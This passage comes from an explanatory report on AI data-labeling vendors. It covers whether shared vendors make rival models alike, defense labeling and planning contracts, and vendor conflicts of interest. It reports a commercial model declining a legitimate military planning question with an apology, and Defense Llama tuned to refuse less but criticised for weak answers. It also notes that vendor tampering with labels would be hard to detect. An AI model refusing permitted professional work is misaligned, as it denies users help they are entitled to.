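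These controls work best when the developer can check an answer without the vendor's help, for example by running code. They are weaker for borderline refusals, where the developer has only its own opinion to judge by and staff have time to read only a small sample. Filters for duplicates and careless work may also miss a consistent slant, and deliberate tampering would be even harder to detect.

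Annotators were easier to supervise when their teams were small. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers could take questions from about 40 annotators in one chat room. By contrast, GlobalLogic's team of specialist raters for Google grew from 25 people in 2023 to almost 2,000 before layoffs began in 2025. Developers can overrule a vendor's guidance only if they know about it, and Anthropic says it learned of Surge's website list on the day it answered a reporter's questions.

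## Whether shared vendors make different developers' models alike

Guidance that a developer never reviews matters more if it reaches several developers. That could easily happen, since Surge AI reportedly serves Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, and some vendors sell the same dataset to several customers. According to the monoculture hypothesis, models from different companies have similar values partly because their developers used the same labeling firms, annotators or ready-made datasets. A model's values here are the considerations it favors when two conflict, such as a patient's wishes and the patient's safety. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) argues more generally that companies that share data and other components spread the same biases through everything they build.

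The hypothesis that shared vendors make models alike implies that two developers' models would have differed more if the developers had hired different vendors. Similarity alone doesn't establish this, because it could have other causes. Whether the models are alike is also disputed, and how alike they appear depends heavily on what researchers measure and what they compare it with.

### How alike the models are

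The best evidence on values comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by researchers at Meta. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests from a set of 60 and picked the best of four answers to each. The researchers had curated three of the answers so that two took opposite sides on some value and one stayed in between. The fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

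The main analysis used two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. If a user mentions a loved one's death, for instance, a traditional answer might appeal to faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time. The other dimension runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

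The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge which side each answer took. People's scores in all five countries were spread widely around the middle. In English, all 21 models landed almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner, which holds only 41 percent of human scores. This tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival values. Each person's score rests on fewer requests than a model's, so chance probably widened the human spread somewhat, but it can't explain why every model leaned the same way.

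*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared the ideas and wording in different models' answers. It tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25, each of which answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. It converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 71 to 82 percent, depending on the pair. Answers from DeepSeek-V3, made by a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, made by an American one, were 81 percent similar. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both models used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching".

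These scores are less striking than they look, because two answers to the same request share a topic anyway. The original study compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which have almost nothing in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs still scored above 80 percent. The original study's pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so the shared topic does not explain all of the likeness. Neither study collected people's answers to the same requests, so it is unclear how much likeness would be normal.

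A single similarity score also hides a lot. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 features, from meaning to the use of headings. For each feature they calculated:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

N measures how similar two models are, using three average differences: D_inter, between two models' answers to the same request; D_intra, between one model's repeated answers; and D_random, between pairs of answers drawn at random from all requests and models. An N of 1 means two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and an N of 0 means they differ as much as random pairs do. N was 0.905 when measured with embeddings, which suggests the models are nearly identical. It was 0.341 for shared wording, and only 0.115 for stock opening phrases and 0.101 for stock closing phrases.

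The trend over time is just as mixed. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average embedding distance between providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when models had to invent unusual uses for everyday objects. It barely fell on the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Qiu and colleagues also found embeddings converging between 2024 and 2026 in five families of open models. Yet the gap between models widened on 14 of the 21 measured features where it changed significantly.

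Other researchers look for shared mistakes, because two models that are both right will agree whether or not they have anything in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In a set with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random guessing. In another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

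Mixing model families reduces shared errors only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether pairs of open models accept the same false claims, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families.

Random guessing is a poor baseline, however, when one wrong option is especially tempting. Suppose models that err pick that option 80 percent of the time and each of the other two wrong options 10 percent of the time. When both err, two unrelated models would then make the same mistake 66 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) adjusted for the difficulty of each question and answer option. Most of the apparent correlations between models shrank, and some turned slightly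 negative. But the adjustment can also hide real similarity. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models no longer looked correlated, because their shared mistakes made the questions look hard.

Shared exam mistakes are weak evidence that two models have similar values. The models can give the same wrong answers about Colombian law and still weigh privacy against safety differently.

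### Rival causes

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to isolate a vendor's effect on the similarity between models. Researchers can see which company released a model but usually not who labeled its data, so they can't sort models by vendor. Kim and colleagues could include a model's company and architecture in their statistical analysis, but they had no variable for the source of its labels. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes the similarity to overlapping web text, similar architectures and overlapping fine-tuning methods. Each of these explanations leads to predictions that don't follow from the vendor hypothesis.

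If shared pretraining text makes models alike, they should be alike before they are trained on any annotator's work, and changing vendors should make little difference. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* using base models, which have only been pretrained. They asked for metaphors about time in a prompt that began "Sure! Happy to help." Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87 percent of its attempts. OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85 percent, and Qwen3 did so in 76 percent.

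The same researchers then fine-tuned Llama on about 1,000 example answers, including one for each topic that compared it to food. The model still produced its usual metaphors instead of the food comparisons. For the time metaphor, its answer changed only after training on five to seven copies of the same odd example. A handful of a vendor's examples may therefore do little to change patterns learned in pretraining. But a real order can contain thousands of examples that lean the same way, which the study didn't test. The study also dealt with metaphors, and its results may not apply to values.

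Models may also become alike because they are trained on other models' outputs. A model should then resemble whichever model wrote its training answers, even in its recurring phrases, whether or not its developer buys human labels. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of Olmo 3, an open model with public training data. The first version learned from the written reasoning of two other models and lost 62 percent of the variety in its answers at that stage. The second learned from a broader mix, and its answers were 38 percent less varied than the base model's at the same stage. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested values, the first version lost 78 percent. The study measured variety within individual models, but if two developers train on outputs from the same few models, their own models would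 probably narrow toward the same answers.

A model's outputs can also enter the labeled data through a vendor, as when Meta's contractors in Brazil had ChatGPT classify posts. One vendor could make two clients' models more alike this way even if its annotators' own opinions never entered the data.

Models may also be alike because their developers write similar guidelines, since all six model families in Chalkidis's survey shared the same broad aims. If so, the resemblance should persist when a developer changes vendors but keeps its guidelines, and should change when it rewrites its guidelines, even if it keeps its vendor. The two explanations are hard to separate when the vendor writes some of the rules, as Surge apparently did with its list of websites for the Anthropic project.

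Similar annotators could produce similar labels even when they work for different vendors. If so, two vendors that both hire young American graduates should deliver similar labels, while a single vendor that hires in Manila and Chicago should get different labels from the two cities. The five-country survey is some evidence against nationality as the main cause, because people's answers were spread around the middle in every country and the models' answers were not. However, annotators aren't a representative sample of any country.

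Annotators can also choose only among the answers they are shown, which models usually write. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time. Standard training methods then failed to teach a model traditional or survival values, even with PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. Prompting one model for four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60 percent, and training on such answers worked much better. A developer that switched to annotators with very different values might therefore get nearly the same model, unless it also changed how it produced the answers.

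If developers tune their models to the same benchmarks, the models should become more alike in what the tests reward but could still differ elsewhere. Models with higher scores should then be more alike, even when their developers share no vendor. The finding that more accurate models share more mistakes is consistent with this, although better models may also just learn more from the same text. Vendors can influence models this way too. Scale AI publishes benchmarks, and a developer that has never bought labels from Scale may still tune its models to do well on them.

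### Style, refusals and values

Vendors most plausibly influence a model's style. Qiu and colleagues compared successive training stages of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two openly documented models, and found that distinctive openings, closings and headings appeared when the models learned from example answers, which vendors sell. But models also differ most in these conventions, and in the five open families the gap in closing phrases grew by 169 percent between 2024 and 2026. Those developers may buy less from the large vendors than OpenAI or Anthropic does. A vendor may well affect how one client's chatbot ends its answers, but there is little sign that shared vendors have given rival chatbots a common style.

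Refusals differ even more between developers. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) asked models to argue each side of public controversies, such as whether sweatshops help poor countries. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 refused 30 percent of the requests and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 8 percent, while GPT-4o and the chat version of GPT-5 refused about 0.1 percent. Surge has reportedly worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if so, sharing a vendor didn't make their refusal rates similar. The gap between the two Claude models also suggests that a developer's own decisions matter a great deal. The test only covers requests to argue a side in a controversy, so vendors could have more influence on safety refusals, such as declining to explain burglary, than it can detect.

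The evidence on models' deeper values is mixed. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from 10 families on simulated tasks in which two values clashed. Care or loyalty ranked first among moral values for 11 of the 14 models, and privacy ranked in the bottom two of a list of everyday values for every model. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models and found that they generally put benevolence, security and self-direction ahead of tradition, power and achievement. Many people might rank these values in the same order, so the models' agreement needn't come from a shared vendor.

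Models look less uniform on questions that divide experts. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models and 25 physicians 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options. Each model nearly always made the same choice when a case was repeated. But the models differed substantially in how much weight they gave to the patient's wishes, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm and fairness, and most fell within the physicians' range. If one vendor had instilled the same medical values across the industry, the models should have differed less.

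If vendors shape models' values, they are more likely to do so through example answers than through preference labels. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that training on example answers largely sets a model's values, and that later training on widely used preference datasets barely changes them. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets express similar values, so annotators' choices carry little information about values. Preference data with a stronger contrast in values did shift the models. Vendors could therefore affect models' deeper values, but no published work directly supports this, and the similarity between models that it would explain appears in some tests and not in others.

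### A test using changes of vendor

Recent breaks between developers and vendors make a better test possible. In June 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google planned to split from Scale AI, and Meta paused its work with Mercor in 2026. If shared vendors make models alike, a developer that leaves should drift away from those that stay. Researchers could estimate the effect as:

Effect = [D(L,S)_after − D(L,S)_before] − [D(S,S′)_after − D(S,S′)_before]

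D is the difference between two developers' models on some measure of values. L is the developer that left the shared vendor, and S and S′ are two that stayed. Suppose D for L and S grows from 0.20 to 0.26, while D for S and S′ grows from 0.20 to 0.22. The estimated effect of leaving is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. Subtracting the second change removes trends that affect all the developers equally, such as a new training method that everyone adopts.

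The hypothesis also predicts that when a developer switches vendors, its models will become more like those of the new vendor's other clients. That would be stronger evidence, because a general drift wouldn't produce it. But this effect also complicates the first comparison, because if Google replaced Scale with a firm that Scale's remaining customers also use, the gap between their models and Google's might not grow.

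The test needs answers from successive versions of each model, including versions that developers have since withdrawn, so someone must have saved them. Researchers should repeat each request many times and in several languages. They could measure values with requests from the five-country survey, refusals with requests from *VAL-Bench*, and style with the 25 features. The scarcest data are dated records, held by developers and vendors, of which vendor supplied what, how much of it went into each model and who wrote the guidelines. Release dates are a poor substitute, because a model released after a break may still learn from labels that its developer bought before the break.

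Many other things change between versions, such as pretraining data, training methods and the developer's own guidelines. Access to the base models would at least separate the effects of pretraining from those of later stages. Meta is a poor comparison for Google because Meta stayed with Scale as a part-owner rather than an ordinary customer. Google and OpenAI may both still be customers of Scale, so it isn't certain who left.

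There are also very few developers to compare. Suppose five developers used the same vendor and one left. Even if vendors had no effect, the leaver's model would change the most one time in five by chance. If two of six developers left, their models would change the most one time in fifteen. A before-and-after study could provide evidence for or against the hypothesis, but it probably couldn't settle it.

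A controlled experiment would be more convincing, and researchers could run it without any developer's records. They would order data from two vendors using identical requests and instructions, then train two open base models from different companies separately on each vendor's data, producing four models. If vendors matter, models with different bases should be closer in values when they share a vendor than when they don't. A second order from each vendor, with new annotators, would show how much labels vary by chance. Surge's experiment with Kimi K2.7 is the closest published experiment, but it used one vendor's data on one model and measured office skills.

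## What defense agencies buy from these firms

The US government's largest known order for data labeling pays for people to mark objects in satellite and aerial images so that software can learn to find them. That work has little to do with chatbots, but defense agencies also buy data preparation, planning software, model tests and adapted language models, some of which closely resemble what AI laboratories buy. The more the military and commercial work overlap, the more easily one client's preferences could influence another client's models.

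### Labels for finding objects in images

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyzes satellite and aerial images for the US military and intelligence services. On September 25, 2025, it awarded Enabled Intelligence, of Falls Church, Virginia, a labeling contract named Sequoia with a ceiling of $708.3 million, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*. The agency can place orders for three years and has an option for four more, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*. The largest labeling contract went to a defense specialist that opened in 2020 and apparently does not also serve AI labs.

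Sequoia supports NGA Maven, a program that applies computer vision to images from surveillance sensors. According to NGA (2024), its algorithms detect, track and classify objects and find patterns, among other tasks. To train a model to recognize vehicles, annotators draw a box around each vehicle in an image and label its type. The trained model then proposes labeled boxes in new images, each with a confidence score, and the software shows an analyst those above a set threshold. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* gives the example of a system that searches satellite images for "targets of interest".

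Engineers usually measure how well two boxes match by intersection over union:

IoU = (area that both boxes cover) / (area that at least one box covers)

Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0. Suppose a truck fills a square of 10 by 10 pixels in a satellite image, and the annotator draws the box 2 pixels too far to the left. The drawn box and the correct box share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the score is 80/120, or 0.67. The same 2-pixel error on an object 100 pixels wide gives 0.96. Small objects need much more careful labeling, and many objects in satellite images are small.

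When objects are rare, even an accurate model can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose analysts search 100,000 image tiles, 100 of which contain a missile launcher. A model that finds 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other tiles will produce 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so about 9 percent of its alerts will be correct. If extra labels on fuel trucks and other look-alikes cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent, almost half of the alerts will be correct.

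Annotation guidelines matter here much as they do for a chatbot. Whoever writes them decides whether to label a truck half hidden by trees, or whether a pickup with a gun on the back is a military vehicle, and the model will repeat those decisions wherever analysts use it. NGA posted the full request for proposals on a classified website, so outsiders can't tell whether its own staff or the contractor's write the guidelines.

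Software is also taking over part of the labeling. In August 2026, Enabled Intelligence announced that the company Seekr would build AI agents to speed up labeling and quality checks, including on NGA programs. *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the vendor has maintained 95 percent accuracy. That figure alone doesn't show whether the errors are misplaced boxes, wrong object types or missed objects, which have very different consequences for an analyst.

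NGA Maven is separate from the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that shows commanders a digital map. NGA made its Maven a program of record, the Pentagon's term for an established program with its own funding, in November 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record*. Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered the same status for the Smart System in a 2026 memo. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command was using the system by then. The memo also moves the system's administration from NGA to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

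Stanley, who heads that office, said that users can now identify a target, choose a course of action and act on it "all from one system", according to a later DefenseScoop article (2026). Detections from NGA's models probably appear on the Smart System's map. If so, a mislabeled image could contribute to a bad strike, but no public record connects a particular label to one.

### Data preparation and planning software

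Scale AI's largest known defense agreement covers almost everything the company sells. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed the five-year agreement in September 2025, with a ceiling of $100 million. Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* reported that the first project was a $40.7 million commitment for "AI-ready data". Preparing such data means cleaning, labeling and organizing an agency's raw files, such as sensor images or reports, so that a model can learn from them or search them.

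On May 6, 2026, Scale announced that the office had raised the ceiling to $500 million. *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026) describes the new figure as the "total potential value" of the same agreement, so it includes the original $100 million. Dan Tadross, who leads Scale's public-sector business, told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the first version. This suggests that orders came close to $100 million within eight months, but Scale's announcement did not give the total ordered.

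The form of the deal partly explains its rapid growth. Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026) identifies it as a production other transaction agreement, a type exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Any part of the department can start a project without a new competition by sending money to a central contracting office, at prices that Scale and the AI office have already negotiated. The AI office pays part of the cost. Harris lists parts of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps among the customers.

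Those customers can order labels for training models from annotators at Scale's center in St. Louis, who work on infrared and radar images as well as ordinary photographs. Under the same agreement, they can also order a platform for adapting and testing language models, short engineering projects, or Donovan, a program that helps staff search large collections of documents and make decisions.

Scale's work on Thunderforge, a military planning system, goes well beyond labeling. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office based in Silicon Valley, awarded Scale a prototype contract to build the system for Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. Military planners read large amounts of material, compare several courses of action and write detailed orders, often under time pressure. The unit wanted software that could summarize the material, draft plans and test each course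 of action in an automated wargame to compare the risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025).

Scale contributed agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in steps. Microsoft supplied the language models. Defense One (2025) reported that Anduril, a defense technology company, supplied Lattice, which combines data from drones and other sensors. None of the published descriptions mentions labeling.

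Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in the second half of its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, in which staff face a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). In autumn 2026 a sponsored page, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, advertised a 36 percent cut in planning time and cited results from the project. The figure is Scale's own. Jeans and Cai report in *Defense Contractor Scale AI Quietly Scrapped Deal With Chinese-Owned TikTok* that an Army colonel had already told the company in 2023 that it had overstated its work with the XVIII Airborne Corps on Donovan. Scale stood by its announcement.

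### Ceilings and payments

Contract totals are a poor guide to how much of this work agencies have bought. The $708.3 million for Sequoia and the $500 million for Scale are ceilings on what agencies may order. Agencies commit money as they place orders and may never reach the ceiling.

Agencies had obligated, or legally committed, far less money to federal AI contracts than the contracts could be worth. In the category that includes professional and technical services, Brookings counted $366 million in obligations on new contracts with a potential value of $1.9 billion. In the information services category, agencies had obligated $17 million of a potential $2.2 billion.

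In January 2022, Scale announced a $249 million award for testing tools and other AI products without mentioning that 70 other companies were eligible for the same money. Jeans and Cai found that Scale had received none of the money by the time of their article, which includes figures up to late 2023. The table shows what is publicly known about the main agreements as of early December 2026.

| Agreement | Maximum value | Money known to be paid or committed |
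|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, labels for Maven, from 2020 | About $100 million over four years | Close to $80 million paid by about late 2023 |
| Scale AI and 70 other firms, testing and AI tools, 2022 | $249 million | Nothing paid to Scale by about late 2023 |
| Scale AI, one-year bridge contract for Maven labels, July 2024 | $24 million | Not established |
| Scale AI, Thunderforge, March 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
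| Scale AI, Pentagon AI office, September 2025 | $500 million since May 2026 | $40.7 million committed to the first project |
| Enabled Intelligence, Sequoia, September 2025 | $708.3 million | Not established |

Scale labeled data for Maven for several years before NGA chose Enabled Intelligence for Sequoia. According to Jeans and Cai, Maven brought in most of Scale's federal revenue as of 2023, but the federal business was small compared with the commercial one. Scale earned about $90 million from public government contracts between 2020 and September 2023. By the end of 2023, the whole company's revenue had reached an annual rate of $750 million, mainly because AI developers wanted human feedback for their language models.

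### Tests, and a model that refuses less

In early 2024 the Pentagon's AI office hired Scale AI to design tests for language models. Scale would write benchmarks for military tasks, such as organizing the findings of after-action reports, and combine the scores with user feedback so that the office could judge which models were ready for military use. In its press release, Scale said the Defense Department had adopted a test method that the company published in 2023, and listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft among its customers. Scale was therefore helping the Pentagon judge models that Scale's other customers might want to sell to the Pentagon. Procurement rules on conflicts of interest address this sort of situation.

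The military can now order testing, among many other services, under the $500 million agreement. But research and experimental defense contracts might not require tests or risk assessments, according to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, argued in the article that the Pentagon's work with the most capable commercial models especially needs such checks.

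Scale's testing work with military users also led to Defense Llama, a version of Meta's open model Llama 3 that Scale announced on November 4, 2024. It was Scale's response to language models on classified networks that, according to Tadross, had refused questions about planning a war. He told DefenseScoop that an officer who gets the reply "You should seek a diplomatic solution" in the middle of an exercise will slam the laptop closed (*Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*, 2024).

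Scale trained the model further on military doctrine, humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. Tadross said the company then used reinforcement learning from human feedback to set the tone. But he described people supplying the reply they would have preferred, which sounds more like writing example answers than choosing between two. Scale modeled the tone on the intelligence agencies' style guides. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) describes the product as a collaboration with Meta and defense experts.

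In a demonstration, Tadross asked Defense Llama and a commercial model which munition would destroy a hardened structure while limiting damage to a nearby civilian building. Defense Llama gave a long answer about the target's hardness, its distance from civilians and the time available. The commercial model replied with an apology and a statement that the question was outside its scope. It also refused to describe Iran's tactics against coalition forces, which Defense Llama explained in several paragraphs.

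A model that refuses less may still give poor answers. The Intercept (2024) reported that weapons experts found mistakes in an advertised reply about bombing a concrete building, and that one expert called it "generic to the point of uselessness". Scale said the image in the advertisement wasn't meant to show what the model could really do.

Defense Llama is the clearest public case of a data-labeling vendor changing a model's refusals for military users. Scale was the model's developer and chose the data, ran the training and delivered the result, so the case doesn't show that a vendor can do the same to a client's model. No published figures show how far the refusal rate fell.

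Scale AI's fine-tuned models for defense may already be out of date. In early 2026 its *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* still offered models built on Llama 3, but the Pentagon was turning to newer commercial ones. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, by September the Pentagon was using these newer models on classified systems and on GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff, where officials could chat with versions tuned for government. Public accounts don't establish whether a labeling vendor helped tune those versions.

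### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The Pentagon has also asked a developer directly for fewer refusals. In July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed agreements, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for the military. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept later sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. One document, P00003, is an expanded version of OpenAI's agreement and calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates".

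OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to that wording. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the department had removed it from the final contract.

Some evidence doesn't fit that account well. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. On February 6, 2026, both sides signed a separate page accepting a version numbered P00003. But a draft and a final text could have the same number, so the signed page doesn't show which wording they accepted.

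Even if OpenAI's account is right, the document shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that behaves differently from the public one. It does not show that a data-labeling vendor was involved, and Biddle does not report that one was. OpenAI could have met such a clause by ordering new comparisons from a vendor, but it could also have changed its own instructions to the model or removed a filter that blocks certain requests.

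### Annotators who didn't know the customer

Gig workers have labeled data for at least one military program without knowing it. In October 2017 Google, then a contractor on Project Maven, sent satellite images and labeling instructions to the vendor CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight. Google used the labels to train its software to tell buildings, trees and other objects apart. Engineers improved the instructions over the following month, and the results improved too.

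Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed the company's role to The Intercept in September 2018. He said the workers didn't know they were working for Google or for the military, and that most customers chose to stay anonymous. Figure Eight had many workers in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia. Google's own employees did know about the project and protested, and the company decided not to renew its Maven contract.

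Appen worked for the military for much longer, but less is known about which workers took part. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found $17 million in contracts that military agencies awarded to Appen between 2005 and 2020, all for language projects (*Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military*, Pulitzer Center, 2026). Between 2015 and 2017, Appen supplied language data for a "tactical language interpreter" under three subcontracts worth $287,500. One mentions the Rivet Joint, an aircraft that intercepts communications and radar signals.

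Two other contracts mention Somali, a language with little ready-made training data. Under one, Appen sold a database of transcribed telephone conversations for building speech recognition systems. The other was an Air Force research project on "speech and audio exploitation technologies". Former managers told the Bureau that international sanctions made it too difficult to pay people in Somalia, so Appen looked for Somali speakers in Kenya.

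One of them, whom the Bureau calls Ismail, had left Somalia as a child and lived in Kakuma, a refugee camp in Kenya. Between 2015 and 2018 he transcribed short recordings, some from news reports or public meetings. He and his friends wondered what the recordings were for, but Appen never told them, and its platform hid even the project manager's name. A manager of Somali teams knew that some of his projects were for military agencies, but didn't always know how the agencies would use the data.

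The Bureau couldn't connect any particular worker to a particular military use. Ismail's transcripts may have gone to a commercial client, and nothing ties the Somali contracts to the Rivet Joint. The reporters also couldn't establish whether the Air Force used Appen's data to process intercepted speech, test a new tool or train a crew. The article's headline, about gig workers in Africa helping the US military, therefore goes further than the evidence. The contracts end in 2020, so they don't show that Appen still has military clients. Appen did not respond to the Bureau.

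The evidence on Figure Eight is more direct than the evidence on Appen, because emails link a batch of images to Maven and a Figure Eight employee confirmed the work. For Appen, contracts identify the buyers and workers describe the tasks, but no document links those tasks to those buyers.

### What military and commercial work share

The best-documented overlap is in the underlying models. Donovan adapted OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Defense Llama began as Meta's Llama 3, and Thunderforge relied on Microsoft's language models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury. The Pentagon later began replacing Claude because Anthropic insisted on restricting its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An official told Vincent in September 2026 that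 about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models.

A vendor's commercial work can reach the military through these models, even if no defense agency has hired that vendor. For instance, if Surge's list of permitted websites changed how Claude answers, some of that change may have reached Central Command's staff. This is an inference, since neither the list's effect on Claude nor the version the military used is known.

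Scale's commercial and defense work also overlap in tools and test methods. The company uses the name Data Engine for both the system behind its commercial training data and the labeling platform it offers the Pentagon. The shared name suggests shared software, but doesn't establish that the two sides share instructions or annotators. The test method the Pentagon adopted in 2024 came out of Scale's work on commercial language models. On a page for government buyers, Scale says it works with the leading commercial model developers and "brings lessons learned" to public-sector projects. Those lessons could be ordinary, such as how to write a clear rubric, or they could include information a client would rather keep private.

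There is less evidence of shared staff. Harris says that Scale trains its annotators specifically for defense tasks, and nothing public shows the same people labeling for both the Pentagon and an AI laboratory. Managers and engineers can probably move between defense and AI laboratory work more easily, because much of what they know doesn't depend on access to any one client's data.

Classified work has more and stronger barriers than unclassified work. Scale offers its products on three government networks: NIPR for unclassified information, SIPR for secret and JWICS for top secret. Users of SIPR and JWICS need a security clearance and may not copy classified files into a commercial training run. Scale also restricts Defense Llama to controlled government environments. In one unclassified project, the images that Google sent to Figure Eight went to a crowd of anonymous workers.

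These barriers restrict the movement of files more effectively than the movement of experience. An engineer on a classified project may learn which kinds of questions make a model refuse. The engineer can't take the prompts out of the project, but may use that knowledge to design a better refusal test for a commercial client.

Of the possible kinds of influence, that of defense work on public chatbots has the least evidence. No public record shows a vendor reusing a defense client's data, rubrics or instructions in a commercial model. Still, Scale's experience with Defense Llama could help it teach another client's model to answer military questions, and Appen has sold data to military agencies and speech datasets from a catalog to software companies.

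## Conflicts among a vendor's clients

Clients seldom object when a vendor uses general experience from one project on the next, but they have reason to when the other client is a rival or when the vendor is grading their models for a government buyer. Scale AI has been in both positions. It has tested its own customers' models, and in June 2025 it sold almost half of the company to Meta, one of those customers. Since March 2026, any vendor that works for both Anthropic and the Pentagon has had clients on opposite sides of a lawsuit.

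Good evidence shows that customers left Scale and that law firms warned defense contractors about dealing with Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that a vendor passed one client's secrets to another or biased a test to suit a client.

### The three kinds of conflict

In US procurement, a contractor has an organizational conflict of interest when its other business could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. Lawyers distinguish three kinds. The clearest definitions are in *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (2025), a rule that the Pentagon and two other agencies proposed in the Federal Register that January but that never took effect.

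Unequal access to information means that a bidder has seen government information that other bidders haven't and that could help it win. Impaired objectivity means that a contractor or its affiliate has a financial or other reason to give the government biased advice. Biased ground rules arise when a contractor, while working on one government contract, influences the requirements or scoring criteria for another and so could skew the competition in its own favor, intentionally or not.

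These categories grew out of legal disputes over contracts, and an earlier Department of Defense proposal traces them to a 1995 decision, *Aetna Government Health Plans*. Congress ordered the government to write them into its purchasing rules in December 2022, but a broad rewrite of those rules has so far left them out. The council in charge of the rewrite plans to issue a policy on the subject later, according to *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild. Faegre Drinker's *Second Quarter 2026 Government Contracts Policy and Regulatory Review* (2026) lists the parts of the rulebook covered by formal proposals of June 23, 2026, and Part 9, which contains the conflict rules, isn't among them.

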